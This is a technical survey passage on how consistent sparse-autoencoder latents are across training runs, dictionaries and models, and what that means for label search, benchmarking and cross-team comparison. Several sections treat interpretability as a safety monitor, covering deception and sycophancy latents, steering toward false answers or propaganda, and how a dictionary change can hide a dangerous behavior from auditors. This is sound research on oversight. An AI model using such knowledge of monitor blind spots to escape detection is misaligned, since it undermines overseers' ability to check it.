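Vague labels make different latents hard to tell apart. He et al. compared labels for 2,000 latents from a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Of the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar decoder vectors, 16% were also among the 10% with the most similar labels when Neuronpedia's default labels were used. With better labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was much lower, at 7%. It would be 10% if labels were unrelated to decoder vectors. Two of the latents have labels that begin "Technical terms related to", one for web development and the other for databases. A search for software terms could return both, along with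 many others. More precise labels identify the first with page styling and the second with code that fills and updates a database.

Absorption makes a label search miss relevant latents even if every label is as good as its examples allow. In the small model trained on children's stories, a 1,000-latent dictionary has a latent for female words that does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue". Someone tracking female characters would search for "female", find this latent, and have no reason to suspect that it misses those names. The latents that do fire on the names would probably be labeled with them, so they might not appear in the results. A count of references to female characters based on the first latent would then leave out every mention of Lily and Sue.

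Replacing the dictionary can change the results of a query even if the model stays the same. A wider dictionary may have several narrow latents in place of one general latent, or it may still have a general latent but with new exceptions. A difference between old and new search results is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents.

Searching by text avoids some of these problems. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model label them. A person then judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. This method would find the latent for "Lily" directly. It still depends partly on labels, because a poor label can lead the judge to reject the right latent.

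### Rare concepts

Labels for rare concepts are the most likely to lose their latents. The rarest latents matched worst across Song and colleagues' Pythia runs, although many still had a close counterpart.

A concept can also be too rare to have a latent in any run. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million working latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents. If the same rule held for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the 50% point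 would be around once in 16,000 tokens. Concepts near that frequency could plausibly have a latent in one run and not in the next, though Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, not runs with different seeds.

A missing latent is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary may still represent the others through combinations of latents. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but a search for the city's name would find neither.

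This matters particularly for safety work, because people who audit a model are often looking for rare behavior. Song and colleagues warn that features for infrequent behaviors, minority groups and languages with little training text may be less consistent between runs, and that researchers who favor consistent features could overlook them. They did not measure this risk. The GPT-2 labels are only partly reassuring. Many labels for unstable latents describe fragments of names and other words, which an audit could probably do without. But most of the labels lost in a retraining belong to latents that return in only some runs, and fewer of these labels seem to be about spelling. For latents with a match in 5–10% of runs, Gerasimov and colleagues found "substring" in only 20.9% of the well-scored labels. Losing even one label could also matter, since an audit may depend on a single latent.

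Suppose a team monitors a model with a latent for a rare and dangerous behavior, and the catalogue then moves to a new dictionary. If the latent has no match there, a search for its label may return nothing, just as it would if the model had never represented the behavior. The team can check by running example texts of the behavior through the new SAE and looking at which latents fire, though such texts are hard to find when the behavior is rare.

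## Comparing findings between teams and between models

Two teams that each report a "deception feature" may not have found the same thing. How to interpret and test their claims depends on whether they studied the same model and used the same dictionary.

| What the teams studied | What "the same feature" can mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one dictionary | The same latent, with the same address | Compare the addresses, then run both teams' texts through the latent |
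| One model, two dictionaries | Two latents with similar directions, activations and effects | Match the latents, then remove or steer with each and compare the outputs |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | A direction that kept its role during fine-tuning | Read one latent in both models, or train a joint dictionary |
| Two independently trained models | Latents that respond to the same texts and have similar effects | Align the two activation spaces, then compare on the same texts |

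Teams that cite the same address are studying the same latent, so they can disagree only about what it does. A shared label is much weaker evidence that they are studying the same latent. One latent might fire when a character in a story lies and another when the model itself misleads a user, and both could be labeled "deception".

A decoder cosine above 0.7 is not enough to show that latents from two dictionaries have the same effect, since many such pairs in Li's image models had different effects. Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine and how many pass the output test, and notes that the same comparison works for steering. Steering tests a claim about deception more directly, because such claims are usually about what the latent makes the model do.

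### When the second team finds nothing

Suppose team A reports that steering with one of its latents makes a model give false answers. Team B has its own dictionary for the same layer of the same model and finds no such latent. B can test A's finding without using its own dictionary, because A's decoder vector is a direction in the model they both study. If A's finding holds, steering with that vector on new prompts should make false answers more common. B should also steer with random vectors of the same length, since steering strongly in almost any direction can make a model's answers worse.

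If A's result holds up, several explanations remain for why B found nothing:

| Explanation | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | B's dictionary has the latent under another label | Compare A's vector with all of B's decoder vectors, and run A's example texts through B's SAE |
| Missed | B's dictionary has no latent for the feature | Add A's latent to B's SAE and see whether it reconstructs the example texts better |
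| Split | Several narrower latents cover the feature | See whether different latents fire on different kinds of example, then steer with them together |
| Absorbed | B's general latent is silent on some examples, where specific latents replace it | Find those examples, and remove the specific latents with and without A's direction in their decoder vectors |
| Different axes | B's latents cover the same region along other directions | Rebuild A's vector from a few of B's latents and steer with the result |
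| False finding | A's latent has no specific effect on deception | Repeat the steering on new prompts, with random directions as a control |

The check for different axes needs a strict limit on the number of latents, because with enough of them B's dictionary can rebuild almost any vector. For the same reason, B should compare the result with how well the same number of latents can rebuild random vectors.

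A model can have a direction that controls a behavior even though no single latent matches it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared three directions in Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on Llama and Qwen3 8B. Another method had found the directions without a dictionary, and steering with them makes the model sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucination. The closest Llama decoder vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. Random vectors would reach less than 0.08, so these latents were related to the directions, but none would pass the usual threshold for a match.

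The dictionary could still express the sycophantic direction by combining several latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the latents closest to it in Llama and averaged their Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. A team that searched for a single sycophancy latent would have wrongly concluded that the model had no such direction.

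B's failure to find a match is weak evidence against A's feature. Suppose the feature has an even chance of being real, and a second dictionary matches 75% of real features, the average reappearance rate in the GPT-2 experiments, and no false ones. Finding no match then lowers the probability that A's feature is real from 50% to 20%. If the match rate is instead 30%, the overlap between the Llama 3 8B dictionaries, the probability falls only to 41%. Both match rates come from runs that differed only in their seed, so the evidence is probably weaker still for two teams with different training recipes. If B can reproduce A's steering result, that should count for much more than the missing latent.

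### Training data and other differences

Two teams will often choose different training text, which may matter more than the seed. An informal comparison on GPT-2 Small changed one setting at a time and counted how many latents had a close counterpart:

| What differed | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|
| Seed (12,288 latents) | 55–56% |
| Type of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 43–60% |
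| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

Overlap was lowest between a dictionary trained on simple children's stories and one trained on RedPajama, a broad collection of text. Even dictionaries trained on RedPajama and the Pile, another broad collection, shared only 29% of their latents. These figures come from one small model, but dictionaries for embedding models also differed considerably when trained on different texts.

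Training text has this effect because an SAE learns latents that reduce its error on the text it sees. A latent for legal citations would not reduce error on children's stories. The text also determines which concepts occur together, so it affects which ones the SAE is likely to merge or absorb. Before team B concludes that its dictionary has no deception latent, it should check whether its training text included the kind of conversation in which team A saw the behavior.

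### Noise in the benchmarks

When two dictionaries disagree, a team may use *SAEBench* to find out which is better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that many differences in *SAEBench* scores are too small to be meaningful.

Chanin scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times on each test, changing only the random seed of the test itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two single scores is

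$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78\,\sqrt{2}\;s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the 95% cutoff when the noise estimate comes from only five runs. Some of the results were:

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a concept from 5 latents (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Recognize a concept from 1 latent (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
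| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR removes latents to correct a biased classifier. TPP removes latents to damage a classifier for one concept without damaging classifiers for related concepts. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

A test with low noise on a single dictionary may still be unable to rank similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three training seeds each, and scored them repeatedly during training. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the others, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. A team that trains each variant once would be choosing among them largely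 by luck.

Some tests also give misleading rankings. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin then used artificial data with known features to test 35 SAEs and a perfect dictionary built from the true features. With SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained ones. Concept recognition did much better, and its scores generally rose with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. But the easiest version barely distinguished between SAEs on single features, where nearly all scored above 0.99 even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

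Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. The most reliable test was the 113-dataset version of concept recognition, but even that had trouble separating variants of one type of SAE. The comparisons during training used only Gemma 2 2B, so other models might give different results. A team that wants to show its dictionary is better than a published one should train several seeds of each type, and a lead of 0.02 on one test is rarely enough.

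### A model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so many directions in the activation space should keep their meaning. The simplest comparison applies the original model's SAE to both models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned with different methods. It finds the base model's most active latent on a set of prompts, then measures the same latent's activation in each fine-tuned model.

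Using the original model's dictionary on a fine-tuned model keeps each latent's index the same, but a drop in a latent's activation is ambiguous. The fine-tuned model may use the feature less, or it may represent the feature along a slightly different direction. The original dictionary may also lack latents for features that fine-tuning added.

When each version of a model has its own SAE, the dictionaries can differ because of the seeds as well as the models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. After light pruning, 50–80% of latents had a match in the original model's dictionary. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model with different seeds matched on fewer than 4% of latents. Pruning can't make dictionaries more alike, so the higher figure probably reflects a shared seed. Using the same seed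 is reasonable for comparing pruning methods, but the 50–80% figure doesn't measure how many of the model's features survived.

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single value $f_i$ for a given token but a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

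In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found two ways in which the L1 penalty creates false "chat-only" latents. A latent looks chat-only, as if fine-tuning created it, when its decoder vector is long for the chat model and almost zero for the base model.

In an extreme form of shrinkage, the penalty can remove a feature from the base decoder when the feature contributes only a little to the base model, even though the base model still represents it.

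The L1 penalty also allows a common feature to come apart into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. The penalty for each latent is

$$f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If both decoder vectors have length one, a common latent adds $2f_i$ to the sparsity penalty. Two separate latents with the same value add $f_i$ each, so the penalty is the same whether training produces one common latent or two separate ones. A limit on the number of active latents favors the common latent, since it counts as one latent instead of two.

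To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{x}\left\lVert \beta\,f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ is the base model's activation vector for text $x$. They divided $\beta_i^{\text{base}}$ by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two causes apart, they also applied the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed these tests, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK latents included several for refusing harmful requests and one for false statements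 by the user.

Even a good crosscoder misses much of what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues inserted what the crosscoder had captured of the chat model into the base model's activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The absence of a chat-only deception latent is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning left deception unchanged.

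### Evidence for features that separate models share

Two independently trained models may have activation vectors of different lengths, and even if they don't, a direction in one may not mean anything in the other. Researchers therefore start by comparing when latents activate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M and the first Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 2B, among other pairs. They ran the same text through both models and matched each latent to the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own.

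They then tested whether the paired decoder vectors were arranged similarly. They used SVCCA to find directions along which the two sets vary together, and RSA to measure whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Almost all pairs of layers after the first were more similar by SVCCA than random pairings, with p-values of at most 0.01. The similarity was weaker by RSA, and stronger for groups of latents about one subject, such as emotions.

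These results support the idea that models learn related features, but they do not show what share of latents have a true counterpart. Lan and colleagues left out pairs that fired mostly on punctuation or padding and kept only pairs with a top token in common, which raised the scores. They used only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire two or three times in that sample, too few for a reliable correlation. They also found that different SAEs do not consistently learn the same universal features.

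*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares models without pairing their latents. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in each model and counts how many neighbors the two models share. The overlap was usually higher with SAE activations than with the original activations, especially between models for different kinds of input, such as images and text. Sparse features therefore seem to make the models' shared structure clearer, though the test doesn't identify which latents correspond.

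### Rotated activation spaces

Even if two models learned the same features, an SAE from one could fail completely on the other. Suppose one model represents plural nouns along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). A latent with encoder vector (1, 0) gives a score of zero on the second model's plural nouns. Rotating the second model's activations by 90 degrees would fix this for every latent, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles.

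McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that models trained from different seeds differ mainly by such a rotation. To find it, McCann ran the same text through nine versions of Pythia 70M and used the Procrustes method, which finds the best rotation (reflections are also allowed):

$$R=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\ \lVert A_2\,O-A_1\rVert_F$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are tables of centered activations from the two models, with one row per token, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Applying the first model's SAE to the second model gave these results, averaged over pairs of models and listed as ranges across layers:

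| | Without alignment | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's values in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

A negative explained variance means that the reconstruction is worse than returning the mean activation every time. The rotation repaired the reconstruction but only partly restored the agreement between individual latents. A team could not assume that a deception latent would still fire on deception after the rotation.

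The high explained variance is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a small model trained to match brackets, McCann's SAE scored 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. After rotation, activations from other seeds scored only slightly better, at 0.98–0.99. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well because their overall spread is similar, even if the features differ. The correlations of individual latents are a better test of whether features are shared.

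Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before alignment, the decoder vectors of SAEs for different Pythia seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93. Randomly rotated activation spaces should have given at most about 0.18. McCann concludes that decoders can match while encoders fail. But the SAEs were trained on only about 65,000 tokens, so the high cosines may come from shared starting weights instead of similarity between the models.

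McCann also reports that the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models, and their results suggest that this is nearly, but not exactly, true. They matched each neuron in one model with its most correlated neuron in another, before and after randomly rotating one model's activations. If neurons were arbitrary axes, rotation would make no difference. Instead, it lowered the average correlation on new sentences from 0.27 to 0.25, and the correlation fell for every pair of models. Two Pythia 160M models trained from different seeds had a higher correlation before rotation, 0.30, but the drop was about the same. Individual neurons therefore recur across models slightly more than chance would predict, but far too weakly to replace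 alignment.

The best alignment may also involve more than a rotation. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) aligned versions of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their seed. An invertible neural network, which can bend a space as well as rotate it, aligned them better than the other methods tested. Early layers were more consistent between seeds than later ones, and fine-tuning made the models differ considerably more.

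Steering vectors also transferred badly between Pythia seeds without alignment. McCann tried three, including one for positive or negative sentiment, and each disturbed the other model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the output of the model it came from. In a blog post on the same work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that steering will work better after rotation. McCann also writes that the rotation account would be refuted if the rotation did not improve reconstruction for a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. The largest models McCann tested have about 70 million parameters.

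### One dictionary for several models

A joint dictionary can learn how two models' features align during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures and split text into different tokens. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn latents that help reconstruct both models' activations, so they reserved some latents for each model and fixed the other model's decoder vectors for those latents at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but also produced more false positives.

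The method found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it made Qwen produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and steering in the opposite direction made its answers more truthful. Steering with a Llama latent made Llama assert American superiority. To check that such latents were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separately trained linear map to transfer their directions to the other model, where steering with them did not have a similar effect. However, most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior.

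"Exclusive" here describes a representation. Llama may contain accurate information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that does what the Qwen latent does. Likewise, finding a deception latent in only one of two models is not evidence that the other cannot deceive.

Other joint dictionaries are meant to number features the same way across models, rather than to find differences between them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE to reconstruct the activations of several image models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does something similar for language models. Adapters translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single TopK SAE with 32,768 latents encodes them. When any two of the four models processed the same input, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. The overlap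 was just as high for OLMo, a model added after the SAE was trained. Latent 19604 fired on numbers such as "three" or "seven" in all of them, so the same latent number could identify a feature in several models.

Teams that share a dictionary can refer to a latent by the same index, but that index applies to only one training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen dictionary with three seeds. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs, but the American superiority latent appeared in only two, as did the narrower latents for particular Chinese political positions. A team that had only the run without the American superiority latent could have reported that Llama had no such latent.

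## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

Several research groups have changed how they train SAEs so that separate runs produce more similar dictionaries. Each method limits some of what can vary between runs in ordinary training, and each has drawbacks.

### Decoder vectors built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where a decoder vector can point. Each one has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so no run can learn a direction far from the data. A separate weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be unmanageable. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centers instead. Averages of centers can't reach the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version adds a small correction:

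$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is a decoder vector, each row of $C$ is a cluster center, $W$ contains the weights, and $\Lambda$ is the correction, whose size the researcher limits.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between runs after one-to-one matching was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Explained variance was nearly the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%. The constraint also seems to improve the directions. Fel and colleagues compared decoder vectors with the directions that three image classifiers use to distinguish classes. With 32,000 latents, the average alignment was 0.17–0.31 for TopK and 0.50–0.62 for the relaxed version.

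Part of the agreement may come from starting both runs with the same decoder vectors. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centers stay fixed and decoder vector *i* starts at center *i*, so two runs that use the same centers begin with identical decoder vectors, whatever their seeds. Clustering a different sample of activations for each run would be a stricter test. The vectors within one dictionary are also more alike than usual, which raises the similarity expected by chance. By the paper's measure of stable rank, one common direction accounts for about 17% of their squared length, compared with under 1% for TopK.

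The method has not yet worked well on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Latents in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups put general latents first but leave the order within each group arbitrary. In their version, the first latent alone has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can, then the first two, and so on:

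$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ latents. Suppose the data contain two perpendicular features of strength 1, one on 50% of tokens and the other on 10%. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct them perfectly in either order. With the ordered loss, the first latent alone leaves an average error of 0.1 if it represents the common feature and 0.5 if it represents the rare one. Every run should therefore put the common feature first.

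Wang and colleagues present a theorem that, under the spark condition, the best solution lists the true features from most to least common. The proof assumes that the best solution has this order, but the loss depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency. If the rare feature in the example had strength 3, leaving it out would add 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss, so it would come first. Ordering also doesn't determine the axes when activations are spread evenly over a plane, because every first direction reduces the error by the same amount.

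On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66, and the average cosine with the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the ordered SAEs agreed less overall than Matryoshka SAEs. They agreed more only among the early latents, up to a cutoff somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048.

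The positions of matched latents had a rank correlation of almost 0.8. In a list of 4,096, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical shift of about 750 places, so a latent's position in one run would still not identify its match in another. The method also needs more computation and reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared SAEs at similar losses.

### A penalty on the weights

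Jedryszek and Crook add a simpler term to the loss, the sum of the squared weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

Their decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so the decoder part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder weights shrink. The penalty probably affects rarely used latents most, because reconstruction does little to keep their encoder weights large. Once a latent's encoder weights are small enough, TopK stops selecting it.

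For TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at *k* = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents were still live. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

Agreement between runs was also unusually low without the penalty. Even with it, only about half of the surviving latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, fewer than Lim and colleagues found on the same layer without a penalty. The penalty may partly compensate for a training recipe that otherwise produces poor agreement.

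Steering with the surviving latents had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. These rates include only latents with a valid label. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled latents had one, but with it only 185 of 300 did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8%.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents. If its dictionaries agreed equally well between runs, researchers could choose a smaller width and skip the penalty. Either way, a catalogue would lose most of its entries, probably starting with the rare concepts.

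### Text the model wrote itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that an SAE learns unreliable latents when its training text contains material that the language model handles poorly. They gave each model only the start-of-text marker, had it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained SAEs on the result. This method changes the training data but not the loss.

Researchers matched the decoder vectors of two dictionary training runs one-to-one and counted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the dictionaries were trained on text the model had written, compared with 13–22% for three collections of instructions and answers. Text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, so it mattered which model had written the text. For Pythia 1.4B, training on its own text gave 71.5%, but two of the three instruction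 collections came within 0.2 points of that.

Cho and colleagues tested five other models with two collections of ordinary web text, the Pile and FineWeb, and the model's own text never came first. For Llama 3.2 3B, the model's own text gave 18%, compared with 22% for each web collection. One possible reason is that text written by the models lacks variety. For example, the first tokens of the texts Gemma 2B wrote covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

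Each comparison uses only two seeds, so small differences mean little. Agreement varied much more between models, from about 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 71% for Pythia 1.4B. The three models with the lowest agreement also had the SAEs with the lowest learning rates. Some of these SAEs may not have trained long enough, since 100 million tokens is a tenth of what Gerasimov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

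The evidence therefore supports avoiding text that is foreign to the model, but it gives no reason to replace varied web text.

### Ensembles

If each run finds only some of the features, several runs together should find more. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines eight SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging trains the SAEs from different seeds and averages their reconstructions. This amounts to one dictionary containing all eight sets of decoder vectors, with every latent's value divided by eight. Boosting trains each SAE after the first on the error left by the earlier ones, so the later SAEs should be less likely to learn the same latents again.

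They compared both with a single SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 94.8% | 0.268 |
| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 97.4% | 0.633 |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 99.5% | 0.583 |

The stability score is the average cosine between a latent and its closest counterpart anywhere in four other ensembles. For a bagged dictionary, that counterpart can come from any of 32 separately trained SAEs. A latent that reappears in only 10% of runs has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four runs, but a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32. Bagging doesn't change the latents each run learned, so it can raise the score a lot without making any latent more reproducible.

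A bagged dictionary also contains many near-duplicates. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by switching off the 20 most relevant latents, bagging did worse than the single wide SAE, probably because copies of those latents remained. A catalogue built from a bagged dictionary would list many features up to eight times. Bagging is therefore better suited to covering more features than to giving each feature one name.

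### The pooled dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues also start from several runs, but remove the duplicates and keep only the latents that come back most often. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

1. They train several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights.
2. They go through the latents of all the runs one by one. A latent enters the pool only if its decoder vector has a cosine below 0.7 with every vector already there.
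3. For each latent in the pool, they calculate the share of the source runs that contain a match.
4. They keep the 16,384 latents with the highest shares and use them as the starting weights of a new SAE.
5. They train this SAE for about 2 million more tokens, a tiny amount compared with the billion tokens behind each source run.

The result of the second step depends on the order of the runs. Suppose latent C has a cosine of 0.75 with both A and B, while A and B have a cosine of 0.65 with each other. If C comes first, the pool includes C but not A or B. If A comes first, the pool includes A and B but not C.

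A few source runs provide enough stable latents to fill most of the new dictionary. A single run has only about 8,550 of them, so latents that reappear less often fill many of the remaining places. In one example, the lowest reappearance rate among the selected latents was about 0.3.

After the brief tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead selected the latents with the lowest shares, the resulting SAE did worse than one started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. Tuning also made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not simply noise.

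The pooled SAE scored about as well as an ordinary one on four tests from *SAEBench*:

| Test | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a concept from 1 latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Label quality | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

By Chanin's noise estimates, described earlier, only the improvement in label quality is clearly larger than the noise, though those estimates come from another dictionary and partly from other settings. Nothing in the table suggests that pooling does much damage.

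Gerasimov and colleagues claim that stability and reconstruction need not conflict in a dictionary assembled from several runs. They do not claim that any single training run could be as stable without worse reconstruction. Pooling requires additional training runs. Two research groups could test how much it helps by each building a pool from their own runs and comparing the results. Their pools should agree better than two ordinary dictionaries do, but this has not been tested.

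### What stability costs in reconstruction

Most changes to a single run reduce reconstruction quality. Hierarchical TopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several limits on active latents, raised the share of stable latents in GPT-2 from 52% to 72% and lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876. An ordinary TopK SAE with a limit of 48 active latents instead of 64 has a similar explained variance of 0.882, but only 56% of its latents are stable. Hierarchical TopK therefore adds more stability for each point of explained variance lost than lowering the limit does.

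Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss measures error. The usual squared error mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary a lot. Training may therefore leave latents along other directions loosely determined. They replaced the squared error with

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r ,$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary loss, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 all directions count more equally. Higher values reduced the unstable share but substantially lowered explained variance. Some of that loss is built in, since explained variance still gives most weight to the directions that the new loss plays down.

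The published results for all these methods are hard to rank:

| Method | Tested on | Measure of agreement | Comparison | With the method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | DINOv2 (images) | Mean cosine, one-to-one | 0.54 | 0.93 | Poor reconstruction on text so far |
| Ordered latents | Artificial data | Mean cosine, one-to-one | 0.57 | 0.66 | More computation |
| Hierarchical TopK | GPT-2 | Stable latents | 52% | 72% | Explained variance down 1.6 points |
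| Weight penalty | Pythia 70M | Strict matches among live latents | under 2% | about 35% | About 90% of latents lost |
| Model's own text | Pythia 2.8B | Matches above 0.7, one-to-one | 13–22% (instruction text) | 29% | No gain over web text in other models |
| Bagging | Gemma 2 2B | Closest match in four other ensembles | 0.27 (one wide SAE) | 0.63 | Eight training runs, duplicates |
| Pooling | GPT-2 | Unstable latents | 10% | substantially lower | Several training runs |

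Only the archetypal and ordered SAEs were evaluated with the same measure, which is nearly the same as PW-MCC, but one result comes from an image model and the other from artificial data. In the remaining rows, figures can be compared only within each row. Ranking the methods would require training them all on the same layer of one language model, with equal explained variance and equal numbers of live latents.

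Pooling currently has the strongest case for cataloguing a language model's features. It keeps a full-sized dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction quality, and it also provides the features' reappearance rates.

### A shared starting point

The easiest way to make dictionaries agree is to start them from the same weights. Two SAEs with the same seed and width are identical before training, so they score 1 on every measure of agreement. Training then makes them differ only to the extent that it moves each latent.

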